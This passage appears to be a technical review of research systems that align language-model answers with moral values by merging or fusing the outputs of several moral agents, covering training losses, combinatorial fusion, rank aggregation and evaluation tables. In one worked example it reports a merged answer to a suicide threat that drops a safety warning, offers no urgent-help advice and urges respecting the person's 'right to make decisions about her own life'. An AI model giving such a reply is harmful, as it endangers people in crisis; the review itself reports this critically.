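The aggregator is another copy of the OpenAssistant model, fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the original weights stay fixed. Its input is the question $x$, the agents' answers $t_1, \dots, t_5$ and the moral profile vector $c$. Its training target is the human reference answer $y$ from the Moral Integrity Corpus. The loss is cross-entropy, which in this setting comes to

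$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j} \log p\,(y_j \mid y_1, \dots, y_{j-1}, x, t_1, \dots, t_5, c),$$

where $y_j$ is the $j$-th token of the reference answer. If the aggregator gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.05 it adds 3.00. Training lowers the total over 91,000 rows, and the aggregator went through them about 60 times.

This loss rewards matching the annotator's wording as well as the annotator's view. If the reference begins "I don't think it's okay", the loss penalises an aggregator that favours "It is wrong", even though the meaning is nearly the same. The loss also doesn't require the aggregator to use the agents' answers, so an aggregator that can predict the reference from the question and the profile alone can learn to ignore the other five texts.

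The profile vector does help where annotators wrote contradictory reference answers to the same prompt, because an aggregator that has a profile can, in principle, give a different answer for each annotator. Dognin and colleagues take the profiles from the corpus, presumably from the foundations that each annotator marked. If so, a profile is a row of ones and zeros that describes one person's rule about one chatbot reply, which is much less than the stable, graded picture of a person's values in the formal definition.

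Such a profile records which values matter to someone but not which side they favour. Two people who both put care first may still disagree about assisted suicide, with one supporting it because it would end a patient's pain and the other opposing it because it would end her life. Their profiles are the same, so the aggregator cannot distinguish between them.

### A merged answer that lost the main point

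Padhi and colleagues gave the system a web interface where users choose from the five values, enter a question and compare the merged answer with each agent's own answer. In their worked example, a user writes that his girlfriend has threatened to kill herself if he breaks up with her that evening, and selects care and fairness.

The care agent answers that even if he suspects manipulation, "Threats of self-harm should always be taken seriously." The fairness agent suggests a neutral third party, such as a therapist or mediator. The merged answer keeps that suggestion almost word for word but drops the care agent's warning. It opens with advice to respect the girlfriend's "right to make decisions about her own life", which appears in neither agent's answer and is dangerous in response to a suicide threat. None of the three answers includes advice to get urgent help.

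Padhi and colleagues present the case as an illustration of personalised answers with transparent reasoning. It is transparent in that a reader can see what the aggregator left out. But the user had asked for care, and the merged answer contains less of it than the care agent's answer. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it does show that a merger can introduce a claim that no agent made, which a majority vote or an average cannot do.

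### The comparison with prompted models

Dognin and colleagues compared CMVA-GS with the untrained OpenAssistant model and with Llama 2, Meta's 2023 family of chat models. They used ROUGE-L and three related scores. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-Lsum is a version of ROUGE-L for texts of several sentences. The systems received different inputs.

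| System | Description of the desired values | Moral agents' answers | Reference answers from the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMVA-GS | Profile vector | Yes | Trained on 91,000 rows |
| OpenAssistant 12B | None | No | None |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Definitions in the prompt | No | Five examples per value in the prompt |
| Llama 2 13B as aggregator | Definitions in the prompt | Yes | None |

CMVA-GS scored highest overall. The untrained OpenAssistant model and the two prompted Llama models came next with fairly similar scores, and the Llama aggregator came last. Dognin and colleagues report these results in a bar chart without exact values. The axis in Padhi and colleagues' version ends at 0.14, so even the best system shared few words with the reference answers.

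The researchers conclude that CMVA-GS is the best aligned with human values. The comparison supports only the narrower claim that a model trained on the corpus's reference answers writes more like them than models not trained on them. The corpus's annotators write short, plain sentences, while chat models tend to write long, careful ones, and that difference alone could produce the ranking. The comparison lacks a control in which the OpenAssistant model is fine-tuned on the same questions, profiles and reference answers but without the agents' answers. If that model had matched CMVA-GS, the five moral agents would have contributed nothing to the score.

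The Llama aggregator is the closest thing to a test of the agents' contribution, and its result is discouraging. It had the moral agents' answers and still did worse than the same Llama model without them. This is not a clean test, because the agents' answers replaced the examples from the corpus, so the Llama aggregator also lost its only samples of the style that the score rewards. (Those examples came from the corpus's test data, which may have helped the other Llama models a little.)

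Later results are similar. In their March 2026 paper, Wu and colleagues merged the whole answers of their own five moral agents and got a BERTScore of 0.8654, just below the 0.8663 of their best single agent. When they repeated this in August with a small general-purpose OpenAI model as the merger, the score was 0.8621. In both papers, a merger with no training for the task failed to beat the best single agent, at least on similarity to the reference answers. The advantage of CMVA-GS over prompted models probably comes more from the aggregator's training than from merging.

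None of these tests checks whether the aggregator follows the profile, which is what the system is mainly meant to do. An average ROUGE score over the whole test set cannot confirm it either. To test it, a researcher would keep the question fixed, change the profile, and ask people whether the answer changed in the right direction.

### Known limitations and later versions

Dognin and colleagues list three limitations. Running several models at once takes a lot of memory and computing power. Six models of 12 billion parameters each, at two bytes per parameter, need about 144 gigabytes of memory. Users may also distrust an answer assembled from several sources, especially if they are unsure how reliable the system is. Finally, biased or unrepresentative training data will affect the agents and, through them, the merged answer. The researchers add that when the data are wrong, reinforcement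 learning can make the problem worse, because an agent keeps learning from its own mistakes.

Memory use is the easiest of these to reduce. Wu and colleagues train their agents as small adapters on a compressed copy of the base model, which fits on one GPU. *VISPA* (2026) describes a way to replace separate agents with a single model by changing its internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, so that it can express several value perspectives in turn.

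The IBM group published a conference version, *Contextual Value Alignment*, in 2025. Its abstract describes the same basic design, in which an aggregator integrates a "subset of possible LLM responses" suited to the user's question and moral preferences. The 2026 papers cite this version for two systems, CVA-GS and CVA-GS-DYN, and list their BERTScores as 0.8728 and 0.8754. Neither the abstract nor the 2026 papers explain what "DYN" changes. It may stand for "dynamic" and refer to choosing which agents' answers to merge for each question, but that is a guess from the name.

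Wu and colleagues keep much of the IBM design, including the five foundations, the corpus and a 12-billion-parameter OpenAssistant base model. They train the agents with DPO instead of PPO, so there is no reward classifier for an agent to exploit. They also drop the moral profile vector, so their system gives every user the same answer to a given question, even though the stated aim in the August paper is still "contextual value alignment". They object mainly that the earlier aggregator combines the agents' answers without measuring how much the agents differ.

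## Combining scores and ranks from five moral agents

Wu and colleagues built VAS-CFA (Value Alignment System using Combinatorial Fusion Analysis) around a measure of those differences. They describe the system in their March 2026 paper for ICASSP, a signal-processing conference. Five moral agents answer a question, and a small language model splits their answers into individual claims. The system then ranks the claims and bases its reply on one of them.

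The ranking step uses combinatorial fusion analysis, a general method for combining several sets of scores for the same candidates. The method grew out of work on search engines. In *Methods of data fusion in information retrieval*, Hsu, Shapiro and Taksa (2002) studied whether to merge search results by score or by rank, and defined the rank-score function that the method still uses.

### Three judges and eight skaters

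An appendix to the August 2026 paper by Wu and colleagues explains the method with an invented figure-skating competition in which three judges score eight skaters. The number in brackets after each score is the skater's rank by that judge's scores.

| Skater | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Sum of scores | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d1 | 9.6 (5) | 9.7 (3) | 9.8 (3) | 29.1 (2nd) | 11 (3rd) |
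| d2 | 9.8 (3) | 9.2 (8) | 9.9 (2) | 28.9 (3rd) | 13 (4th) |
| d3 | 9.7 (4) | 9.9 (2) | 10 (1) | 29.6 (1st) | 7 (1st) |
| d4 | 9.5 (6) | 9.3 (7) | 9.7 (4) | 28.5 (6th) | 17 (7th) |
| d5 | 9.9 (2) | 9.4 (6) | 9.5 (6) | 28.8 (4th) | 14 (5th) |
| d6 | 9.4 (7) | 9.6 (4) | 9.6 (5) | 28.6 (5th) | 16 (6th) |
| d7 | 9.3 (8) | 9.5 (5) | 9.4 (7) | 28.2 (7th) | 20 (8th) |
| d8 | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 7 (8) | 27.0 (8th) | 10 (2nd) |

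Skater d8 gets a perfect 10 from two judges and a 7 from the third. Adding the scores puts d8 last, and adding the ranks puts d8 second.

Each judge is a scoring system. A scoring system $A$ has a score function $s_A$, which gives every candidate $d$ a number, and a rank function $r_A$, which gives rank 1 to the highest score, rank 2 to the next and so on. The rank-score function $f_A$ links the two:

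$$f_A(i) = s_A\left(r_A^{-1}(i)\right).$$

Here $r_A^{-1}(i)$ is the candidate at rank $i$, so $f_A(i)$ is the score the judge gave that candidate. The function $f_A$ shows how the judge spreads scores from first place to last, but not which candidate got which score. To compare judges, researchers first rescale each judge's scores so the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
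|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Judge 2 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Judge 3 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

The August paper gives 0.75 for Judge 2's second place, but 9.9 on a scale from 9.2 to 10 works out to 0.875. Judge 1's and Judge 2's scores fall in fairly even steps. Judge 3's scores stay near the top for seven places and then drop to zero.

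### What cognitive diversity measures

Cognitive diversity is the distance between two such curves. For $n$ candidates,

$$CD(A,B) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_A(i)-f_B(i)\right)^2}.$$

For the skating judges, this gives distances of 0.05 between Judges 1 and 2, 0.37 between Judges 1 and 3, and 0.40 between Judges 2 and 3. The papers use different divisors. The August paper divides by $n$, the March paper by $n-1$, and *Enhancing SDG-Text Classification with Combinatorial Fusion Analysis and Generative AI* (Xu, LaFleur and colleagues, 2026) by $n-2$. For a given set of candidates, changing the divisor multiplies every distance by the same factor, so it does not affect the relative weights the method derives from them.

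A scoring system's diversity strength is its average distance from the other systems. With $t$ systems,

$$DS(A_j) = \frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{k \neq j} CD(A_j, A_k).$$

Judge 3 has a diversity strength of 0.39, against 0.21 for Judge 1 and 0.23 for Judge 2.

Cognitive diversity measures how differently two judges space their scores, not how much their rankings disagree. Eight skaters make 28 pairs, of which Judges 1 and 2 put 11 in opposite orders and Judges 1 and 3 put 13. By that count the two pairs of judges disagree about equally, yet one has a cognitive diversity of 0.05 and the other 0.37. Two judges with exactly opposite rankings would have a cognitive diversity of zero if they spaced their scores in the same way.

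It doesn't follow from the formula that a low value of the diversity measure indicates redundancy between two models, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Diversity-Aware Ensemble of Quantum-Classical Models via Combinatorial Fusion*. This matters a good deal for moral agents, because the claim that the loyalty agent ranks highest could be the one that the authority agent ranks lowest, and the measure could still be zero.

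### Four combinations and 26 groups

The method can combine scores or ranks, and it can weight the systems equally or by diversity strength. That makes four combinations. For a group of $t$ systems, the two unweighted ones are the average score combination (ASC) and the average rank combination (ARC):

$$s_{ASC}(d) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j} s_{A_j}(d), \qquad s_{ARC}(d) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j} r_{A_j}(d).$$

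The candidate with the highest average score wins under ASC, and the one with the lowest average rank wins under ARC. Weighting each system by its diversity strength (DS) turns these into WSCDS for scores and WRCDS for ranks:

$$s_{WSCDS}(d) = \frac{\sum_j DS(A_j)\, s_{A_j}(d)}{\sum_j DS(A_j)}, \qquad s_{WRCDS}(d) = \frac{\sum_j \frac{1}{DS(A_j)}\, r_{A_j}(d)}{\sum_j \frac{1}{DS(A_j)}}.$$

WSCDS combines scores and weights each judge in proportion to its diversity strength, while WRCDS combines ranks and weights each judge by the inverse. Judge 3, whose curve differs from the others, gets 47% of the weight under WSCDS and 22% under WRCDS. WRCDS may use the inverse because better items have higher scores but lower ranks. However, a weight sets how much influence a judge has, which need not reverse when the scale does.

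*InFusionLayer* (Roginek, Xu and Hsu, 2026), a software tool for combinatorial fusion, uses the same inversion when weighting models by accuracy, so more accurate models have less influence on its weighted rank combination. This looks more like a side effect of the formula than a deliberate choice.

The method also tries every group of systems. Five systems form 10 groups of two, 10 groups of three, 5 groups of four and 1 group of five:

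$$\binom{5}{2}+\binom{5}{3}+\binom{5}{4}+\binom{5}{5} = 10+10+5+1 = 26.$$

The sum printed in the March paper starts at groups of one, which would give 31 groups instead of 26. With four combinations for each of the 26 groups, one question produces 104 rankings. Many of these must be identical. The August paper's pseudocode calculates diversity strength from the distances between systems within each group. A group of two has only one distance, so both systems get the same weight, and weighting changes nothing in 10 of the 26 groups.

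### One skater, four different places

The August paper gives the plain sums of scores and ranks for d8. The other rows below follow from the same data.

| Method | Place of d8 |
|---|---|
| Average of the original scores | 8th |
| Average of the rescaled scores | 2nd |
| Rescaled scores weighted by diversity strength | 7th |
| Average of the ranks | 2nd |
| Ranks weighted by inverse diversity strength | 1st |

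Wu and colleagues present the example as a case of manipulation, in which Judge 3 unfairly marks down skater d8 and ranks limit the damage. Ranks do limit it, because Judge 3 can do no more than put d8 last, however low the score. But the low score still changes the result, since d8 would have won if Judge 3 had ranked the skater fourth or higher.

Rescaling the scores protects d8 almost as well as switching to ranks. Once every judge's scores run from 0 to 1, the 7 lowers d8's total only as much as a last place from any other judge would, and d8 comes second with a total of 2.00, against 1.99 for d1. The contrast in the appendix therefore depends on adding the scores without rescaling them. Researchers in this field handle this step inconsistently. Xu and colleagues rescale scores before combining them in their study of United Nations texts, while the March paper mentions normalised scores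 only when it introduces the rank-score function.

The same property is a drawback when the low score is honest. Judge 3 may have seen a fall that the other two missed. Suppose the eight candidates are pieces of advice, and the care agent gives d8 a 7 because it could get somebody killed. The agent's ranking puts d8 last, but it would also do so if the agent had found d8 only slightly worse than the rest and scored it 9.3. The sum of the original scores preserves the difference, since a 9.3 would have given d8 a total of 29.3 and second place. Wu and colleagues suggest that the graph of the rank-score functions can reveal a biased judge. It can show that a judge is unusual, but it can't distinguish a cheat from a judge with a grave objection because their curves look the same.

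In VAS-CFA, a classifier produces the scores, so an extreme score is either an error or a real signal. Protection against manipulation therefore matters less than in a skating competition, where a judge may have a motive to cheat.

### Average rank is the Borda count

With $n$ candidates, the Borda count from the shop case gives $n-r$ points for rank $r$. A candidate's total over $t$ voters is $tn$ minus the sum of its ranks, so the candidate with the lowest average rank always has the most points. Skater d8 gets 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 points, which matches the formula's 24 − 10, and d3 wins with 17. ARC is equivalent to a Borda count, and WRCDS is a Borda count that gives some voters more weight.

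It also has the Borda count's best-known weakness, which is that adding a candidate can reverse the order of two others. If skater d3 does not compete, everyone ranked below d3 moves up a place. The ranks of d1 become 4, 2 and 2, with a sum of 8, and those of d8 become 1, 1 and 7, with a sum of 9, so d1 is ahead. When d3 enters, d1's sum rises to 11 and d8's only to 10, which puts d8 ahead even though no judge has changed their mind about either of them.

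Sums of unscaled scores don't have this problem, because the totals for d1 and d8 don't depend on which other options are included. But Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that uses only rankings and meets a few other basic conditions will sometimes let a third option change the order of two others.

The best-known alternative is the Kemeny median, the ranking that disagrees least with the voters' rankings. Disagreement is the number of pairs of candidates that each voter ranks the other way round, summed over all voters. In the skating case, the Kemeny median puts d8 first because two of the three judges prefer d8 to every other skater. The Borda count puts d3 first because Judge 3 ranks d8 so low. The Kemeny median follows the majority in each pairing where it can, while the Borda count also depends on how low the minority ranked a candidate.

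Skater d8 stays ahead of d1 in the Kemeny median whether or not d3 competes. With some sets of rankings, removing a candidate can change the order of the others, because majority preferences can form a cycle. In this example, a majority prefers d2 to d1, d1 to d5, and d5 to d2. Finding the Kemeny median by brute force also takes a lot of computation, as 14 candidates have about 87 billion possible orders.

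Wu and colleagues average ranks in "Kemeny rank space", a term used in both 2026 papers, but they do not compute a Kemeny median. The term refers to the set of all possible rankings, including those with ties, together with a way to measure the distance between them. Three candidates have 13 possible rankings, 6 of them without ties. In the August paper, tied candidates each get the average of the places they share, so two candidates that share second and third place both get 2.5.

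### From five answers to one moral claim

The candidates in VAS-CFA are claims taken from the agents' own answers. Wu and colleagues train the five agents separately with DPO, each for one pass through its data. Neither paper states how the researchers formed the answer pairs for DPO, but presumably they treated the annotator's revised answer as preferred and the chatbot's original reply as rejected. According to the August paper, they trained each agent only on the rows labelled with its value. Since a row can carry several labels, the agents probably share some training data.

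Each agent then answers the test question. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, splits the answers into moral units, which are phrases or short sentences that each state one moral claim. In the March paper's example, the care agent writes "Promoting intelligence should be prioritized to ensure your child grows up healthy and prosperous". The model splits this into three units: promoting intelligence should be a priority, it is important for your child to grow up healthy, and it is important for your child to grow up prosperous.

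Wu and colleagues give two reasons for this step. Mergers can be incoherent, and the agents' answers cover several themes, while the corpus's reference answers usually contain only one or two moral ideas.

In the example, the cutting loses the care agent's claim that intelligence leads to health and prosperity, which a reader could dispute. Two of the three resulting units are truisms that almost any parent would accept.

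A longer example in the August paper, about what would have happened if global recycling had never started, produces 14 units. The care agent supplies four of them, and the authority and loyalty agents supply two each, so an agent that makes more separate points gets more candidates into the pool. Several of the units are not moral claims. One is the factual claim that recycling reduces pollution. Two others, from the care and fairness agents, are both predictions of much higher pollution without recycling. Adding near-duplicates like these can change the order of two other candidates in a Borda count, and their number depends on how GPT-4.1 nano divides the sentences.

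### One classifier in place of five judges

After pooling the units, VAS-CFA uses a separate "moral classifier", rather than the moral agents, to score each unit on the five values. Wu and colleagues train the classifier on the corpus's revised answers and their value labels. A small text model turns each answer into a vector, and a logistic regression estimates from the vector how likely each of the five labels is. For a pooled unit, these five estimates are its scores. The researchers treat the care scores of all the units as the care agent's scoring system, the loyalty scores as the loyalty agent's, and so on.

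The agents only write the candidates, which weakens the comparison with a panel of judges. One classifier produces all five columns from one vector, so the care agent never evaluates the loyalty agent's claims, or even its own.

A high score is also hard to interpret. The classifier learns which values annotators associated with an answer, and they may associate an answer with loyalty even if it endorses disloyalty. "It's fine to drop a friend who bores you" would plausibly get a high loyalty score. A claim that scores high in all five columns touches on many values, but it isn't necessarily a good answer or a fair compromise.

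The system then fuses the columns. Under each of the four combinations, each of the 26 groups of columns produces one top unit. For each combination, VAS-CFA keeps the top unit closest to the reference answer used for the test, an advantage that competing systems do not have. A language model then rewrites the chosen unit as a reply to the user's question, with an instruction to preserve its moral content.

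In the shop case, the output might rest on the claim that the user should speak to her friend herself or on the claim that shop rules require a report, but not both. Wu and colleagues describe the framework as a way to resolve conflicts between moral perspectives, and this version does so by dropping every claim except one. The result is easier to trace than one from the trained aggregator in the IBM system, because a researcher can look up which agent supplied the claim. The final model also has less room to introduce a claim that no agent made.

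### The results on both scores

The March paper reports averages over the corpus's test set. "Whole answers merged" is a merger of the five uncut answers.

| System | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Authority agent | 0.0925 | 0.8569 |
| Care agent | 0.0821 | 0.8533 |
| Fairness agent | 0.1249 | 0.8628 |
| Loyalty agent | 0.1376 | 0.8663 |
| Sanctity agent | 0.1343 | 0.8653 |
| VAS-CFA, average score | 0.1594 | 0.8831 |
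| VAS-CFA, weighted score | 0.1598 | 0.8832 |
| VAS-CFA, average rank | 0.1691 | 0.8847 |
| VAS-CFA, weighted rank | 0.1692 | 0.8849 |
| Whole answers merged | 0.1318 | 0.8654 |
| CVA-GS-DYN (IBM) | 0.1450 | 0.8754 |
| CVA-GS (IBM) | 0.1120 | 0.8728 |

All four versions of VAS-CFA score higher than every other system on both measures. The weighted rank version leads the loyalty agent, the best single agent, by 0.0316 on ROUGE-L and 0.0186 on BERTScore, and leads CVA-GS-DYN, the better of the two IBM systems, by 0.0242 on ROUGE-L and 0.0095 on BERTScore. If the researchers used the default BERTScore model, rescaling would increase the two BERTScore leads to about 0.11 and 0.06.

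Part of the lead over the single agents may come from length. A reply built on one short claim is closer in length to a reference answer than an agent's full reply, which tends to raise ROUGE-L. A fairer baseline would be one claim chosen at random from the loyalty agent's answer and rewritten in the same way. The March paper has no such control, so its table doesn't show how much of the lead comes from choosing a good claim rather than from giving a shorter reply.

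The gaps among the four versions are much smaller. Using weighted ranks instead of weighted scores raises ROUGE-L by 0.0094 and BERTScore by 0.0017. If the answer and the reference each have 12 words, the ROUGE-L gain equals one more matching word for about every nine answers.

Weighting by diversity strength adds even less, between 0.0001 and 0.0004. Wu and colleagues write that these weights produce a "desirable non-linear combination" of the agents, but the results in the table are no reason to prefer them to a plain average. Wu and colleagues report no margins of error. If the BERTScores of individual answers have a standard deviation of around 0.03, the average over 11,400 rows has a standard error of about 0.0003. In that case, the difference between ranks and scores is probably real, but the gain from weighting could easily be noise.

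The two measures also rank the older systems differently. CVA-GS has a lower ROUGE-L than three of the five single agents but a higher BERTScore than all five.

### Why ranks might beat scores

Wu and colleagues attribute the advantage of ranks to cognitive diversity between the agents. They cite Hsu and Taksa's *Comparing Rank and Score Combination Methods for Data Fusion in Information Retrieval* (2005) for the finding that rank combination tends to do better when cognitive diversity is larger. To support this for moral questions, the March paper plots the five rank-score functions for one test question. The functions visibly differ, and rank combinations also beat score combinations on that question.

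One question isn't enough to establish the link, and a difference in scale would be a simpler explanation. A logistic regression tends to give common labels higher and more widely spread probabilities than rare ones. If VAS-CFA averages those probabilities without rescaling them, the column with the widest spread has the most influence on which unit wins. Ranks remove this advantage because every column runs from first place to last. In the skating example, rescaling alone moved d8 from eighth place to second, and it might close much of the gap between scores and ranks here too. Wu and colleagues could test this by rescaling each column before averaging.

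Later work from the same research group at Fordham University gives the diversity explanation little support. In their study of quantum and classical classifiers, Xu and colleagues describe as a theorem the claim that combining ranks beats combining scores when cognitive diversity is high enough. They chose five models for each of four data sets, partly for their high cognitive diversity, and tried every combination. Combining scores gave the best result on each data set.

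Wu, Tsaryk and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion*, used five classifiers to predict from people's eye movements which of two faces they preferred. The best average score and average rank combinations tied, with 65 correct among their top 70 predictions. With diversity weights, nine score combinations and two rank combinations reached 64. The researchers left ranks out of the first round of fusion because one classifier gave many items the same score, and the resulting ties made its ranking uninformative. These results suggest that high diversity is a poor guide to which combination to use, but they don't refute the 2005 finding, since neither study tests whether the diversity was high enough for rank combinations to do better.

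Combinatorial fusion has another condition that VAS-CFA may not meet. Xu and colleagues report from earlier work on UN texts that combining models improves precision only if the models are individually accurate as well as diverse. In that work, each model predicts a category. In VAS-CFA, the care column estimates how much a claim resembles answers labelled care, but the system is tested on similarity to an annotator's answer. The March paper doesn't report how well any single column picks out claims that resemble the annotator's answer, so it is unclear whether the five scoring systems are accurate in the way the method requires.

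Results on the test set could directly settle whether the explanation about diversity is right, because each test question has its own five curves and therefore its own cognitive diversity. If it is right, the lead of ranks over scores should grow with a question's cognitive diversity.

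## Fusing in several layers

If one round of fusion gives better claims than the single agents do, fusing the results again might improve them further. Wu and colleagues tested this in August 2026 with MCF-CVA (Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion for Contextual Value Alignment). The system keeps VAS-CFA's five moral agents and moral classifier, but ranks pairs of claims instead of single claims and repeats the fusion for up to six layers.

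### Pairs of moral claims

In the August paper's recycling example, MCF-CVA joins each of the 14 moral units to every other one, which gives 91 candidates:

$$\binom{14}{2} = \frac{14 \cdot 13}{2} = 91.$$

The winning pair is the care agent's claim that pollution would probably be much higher today without recycling and the fairness agent's claim that recycling programs conserve the shared environment by reducing waste and reusing materials. GPT-4.1 nano merges them into one sentence. The annotator's reference answer makes much the same two points, but the merged sentence's ROUGE-L is only 0.18 because it has 32 words and shares four of them, in order, with the 12-word reference.

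The example shows little about moral pluralism. Both claims are factual, and any of the five agents could have made them. The units about public order, cooperation between nations and the purity of land and water all drop out.

Wu and colleagues chose pairs as a compromise. They write that a pool of single units would often be too small for robust fusion. Groups of three would give 364 candidates for this question, and the number of claims in each answer would have to be a multiple of three.

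Pairing still favours agents that make many separate points. At least one of the care agent's four units appears in 46 of the 91 pairs, while at least one of the authority agent's two units appears in only 25.

The two claims in a pair can conflict. In the shop case, one candidate could pair "speak to her yourself" with "shop rules require a report". A good merger might turn these into the conditional plan, but a poor one might tell the user to do both. The classifier's five scores can't show which will happen.

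### Expansion and reduction

For each question, MCF-CVA goes through these steps:

1. The moral classifier scores every pair on the five values, which gives five scoring systems, as in VAS-CFA.
2. In the expansion step, MCF-CVA combines these systems in the same 104 ways as VAS-CFA and treats each result as a new scoring system.
3. In the reduction step, it calculates the diversity strength of each of the 104 systems and keeps the five with the highest values.
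4. It repeats both steps on the surviving five until their highest diversity strength falls below 0.05 or the process reaches six layers.
5. It averages the ranks that the last five systems give each pair, and GPT-4.1 nano turns the top pair into a reply.

As described, this procedure selects a pair without consulting the reference answer, unlike VAS-CFA. The pseudocode doesn't show how the system puts average ranks, where low is best, on the same scale as average scores, where high is best.

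After the first reduction, each system combines more than one value. Suppose five systems remain, each a plain average of scores. One averages fairness and sanctity, another averages fairness and care, and the other three average fairness and sanctity with either authority, care or loyalty. If MCF-CVA averaged these five systems again, fairness would have 40% of the total weight, sanctity 30%, care 17%, and authority and loyalty 7% each. Nobody chose these weights, and they can change from question to question with the shapes of the score curves.

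The reduction step can also remove the diversity it selects for. Suppose 84 of the 104 systems share one rank-score curve, the other 20 share a different one, and the distance between the curves is 0.3. A system in the smaller group has a diversity strength of 84 × 0.3 / 103, or 0.24, and a system in the larger group has 0.06. The step therefore keeps five systems from the smaller group, and the distance between any two of them is zero. Real curves rarely match this exactly, but the example shows that five systems can each be far from the average system and still be close to one another.

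### Selecting for difference alone

Wu and colleagues write that four to six base systems are ideal as long as they are "relatively good (close to the target) and diverse". When MCF-CVA reduces the set of systems, it enforces diversity but does not check whether the remaining systems are good.

Earlier versions of the method enforced both. *Preference Prediction Based on Eye Movement Using Multi-layer Combinatorial Fusion* (2018) describes a reduction step that uses both performance and diversity. *Combining Multiple Ranking Systems on the Generalized Permutation Rank Space* (Zhong, Hurley and colleagues, 2019) sets out the expansion-and-reduction algorithm that the August paper cites. This algorithm first keeps only the combinations that beat every original system. It then picks systems that rank high in both performance and diversity, and it stops when a layer brings no improvement.

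Zhong and colleagues tested this on simulated rankings of ten items, using a distance that is 0 for the correct ranking and 1 for its reverse. One group of six rankings started at distances between 0.44 and 0.49, hardly better than random order, and five layers brought the best result down to 0.09. Another group reached only 0.40. Each layer used the correct ranking to decide which combinations to keep, so the experiment shows that layers can approach a known target, but MCF-CVA has no known target when a user asks a new question.

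Wu and colleagues could still have scored the recipes for the 104 first-layer combinations on the corpus's validation rows and removed the weak ones before testing, because the recipes are the same for every question.

A study with Hsu as a co-author helps explain why quality matters. Sniatynski, Shepherd and colleagues (2024), in *The DIRAC framework*, averaged many pairs of simulated rankings and checked when the average was closer to a target ranking than the better of the two. They then found the same boundary in medical data, where they used pairs of X-ray measurements of body fat to predict MRI measurements. A standard formula for averages shows roughly where the boundary lies. If two rankings have correlations $a$ and $b$ with the target and $\rho$ with each other, the correlation of their average with the target is

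$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}.$$

With $a = 0.6$, $b = 0.5$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the average reaches 0.64 and beats both rankings. If $b$ is only 0.3, the average falls to 0.52, which is worse than the better ranking alone. If the two rankings are also unrelated ($\rho = 0$), the average returns to 0.64. Diversity can therefore make up for some weakness, but how much depends on all three numbers.

Sniatynski and colleagues measure diversity by how much two rankings disagree about the order of the items. MCF-CVA uses cognitive diversity, which compares only the shapes of the score curves. The result from Sniatynski and colleagues therefore lends little support to MCF-CVA's reduction step, even when the systems are equally good.

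A similar condition appears to apply to fusing whole answers. In Mixture-of-Agents, several language models answer a question, and a model then writes a new answer from theirs, sometimes over several layers. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) compares mixing different models with drawing all the answers from one model, and finds that the added diversity from mixing can help when the models are of similar quality.

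### When the process stops

Most questions need only a few layers. Wu and colleagues report where each of the 11,375 test questions stops.

| Layer | Questions that stop there | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,552 | 13.6% |
| 2 | 5,457 | 48.0% |
| 3 | 2,988 | 26.3% |
| 4 | 1,056 | 9.3% |
| 5 | 248 | 2.2% |
| 6 | 74 | 0.7% |

The system uses 2.4 layers on average, which Wu and colleagues see as adapting its depth to the question. But fusing stops when the score curves look alike, even if the systems disagree about the answer. Judges 1 and 2 in the skating example often rank the skaters differently, yet their cognitive diversity of 0.047 is below the threshold of 0.05.

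The threshold has no theoretical basis yet. Wu and colleagues observe that diversity usually falls from layer to layer, but they acknowledge having no formal account of how it changes or when the process must converge. Only the six-layer limit guarantees that the process ends.

They also give layer-by-layer results for two questions that ran unusually long. The figures below are the BERTScores of the best combination at each layer.

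| Layer | Question 822 | Question 2835 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8621 | 0.8756 |
| 2 | 0.8659 | 0.8698 |
| 3 | 0.8596 | 0.8708 |
| 4 | 0.8596 | 0.8755 |
| 5 | 0.8659 | 0.8755 |
| 6 | stopped | 0.8797 |

The score for question 822 did not improve after the second layer. The score for question 2835 fell, then recovered and ended 0.0041 above its first-layer value. These are only two questions, but their scores don't seem to improve steadily with more layers.

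The paper is also inconsistent about which score counts as a question's result. The procedure ends by averaging the ranks of all five remaining systems. But for question 822, Wu and colleagues report a final result of 0.8659, and in their table, that score belongs to combinations of two or three systems. Finding the best combination requires the reference answer. If the averages for the whole test set also use the best combination, they overstate how well the system would do for a real user.

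### Results on the Moral Integrity Corpus

Averaged over the test set, multilayer MCF-CVA has the highest BERTScore of all the systems that Wu and colleagues compare.

| System | BERTScore |
|---|---|
| Loyalty agent (best single agent) | 0.8663 |
| Two-round debate among the five agents | 0.8698 |
| CVA-GS-DYN (IBM) | 0.8754 |
| VAS-CFA | 0.8849 |
| MCF-CVA, one layer | 0.9007 |
| MCF-CVA, several layers | 0.9098 |

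In each round of the debate, every agent read the other four agents' answers and revised its own. Wu and colleagues suggest that the debate did worse because of its "underlying architecture". They do not say how they got one score from five revised answers.

The extra layers raise the average by 0.0091. The two versions of MCF-CVA presumably give the same reply to the 1,552 questions that stop at layer 1, so the average gain on the other 9,823 would be about 0.0105, which is probably too large to be sampling noise. The reason for the gain is less clear, because the later layers receive no new information about the question and select systems only by the shapes of their curves.

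To find out which parts of MCF-CVA matter, Wu and colleagues removed them in turn. Researchers call this an ablation study.

| Version | One pair | Two pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Full MCF-CVA (top-ranked pairs) | 0.9098 | 0.8936 |
| Random pairs instead of top-ranked pairs | 0.8827 | 0.8701 |
| Top-ranked pairs without the final merging | 0.9075 | 0.8916 |

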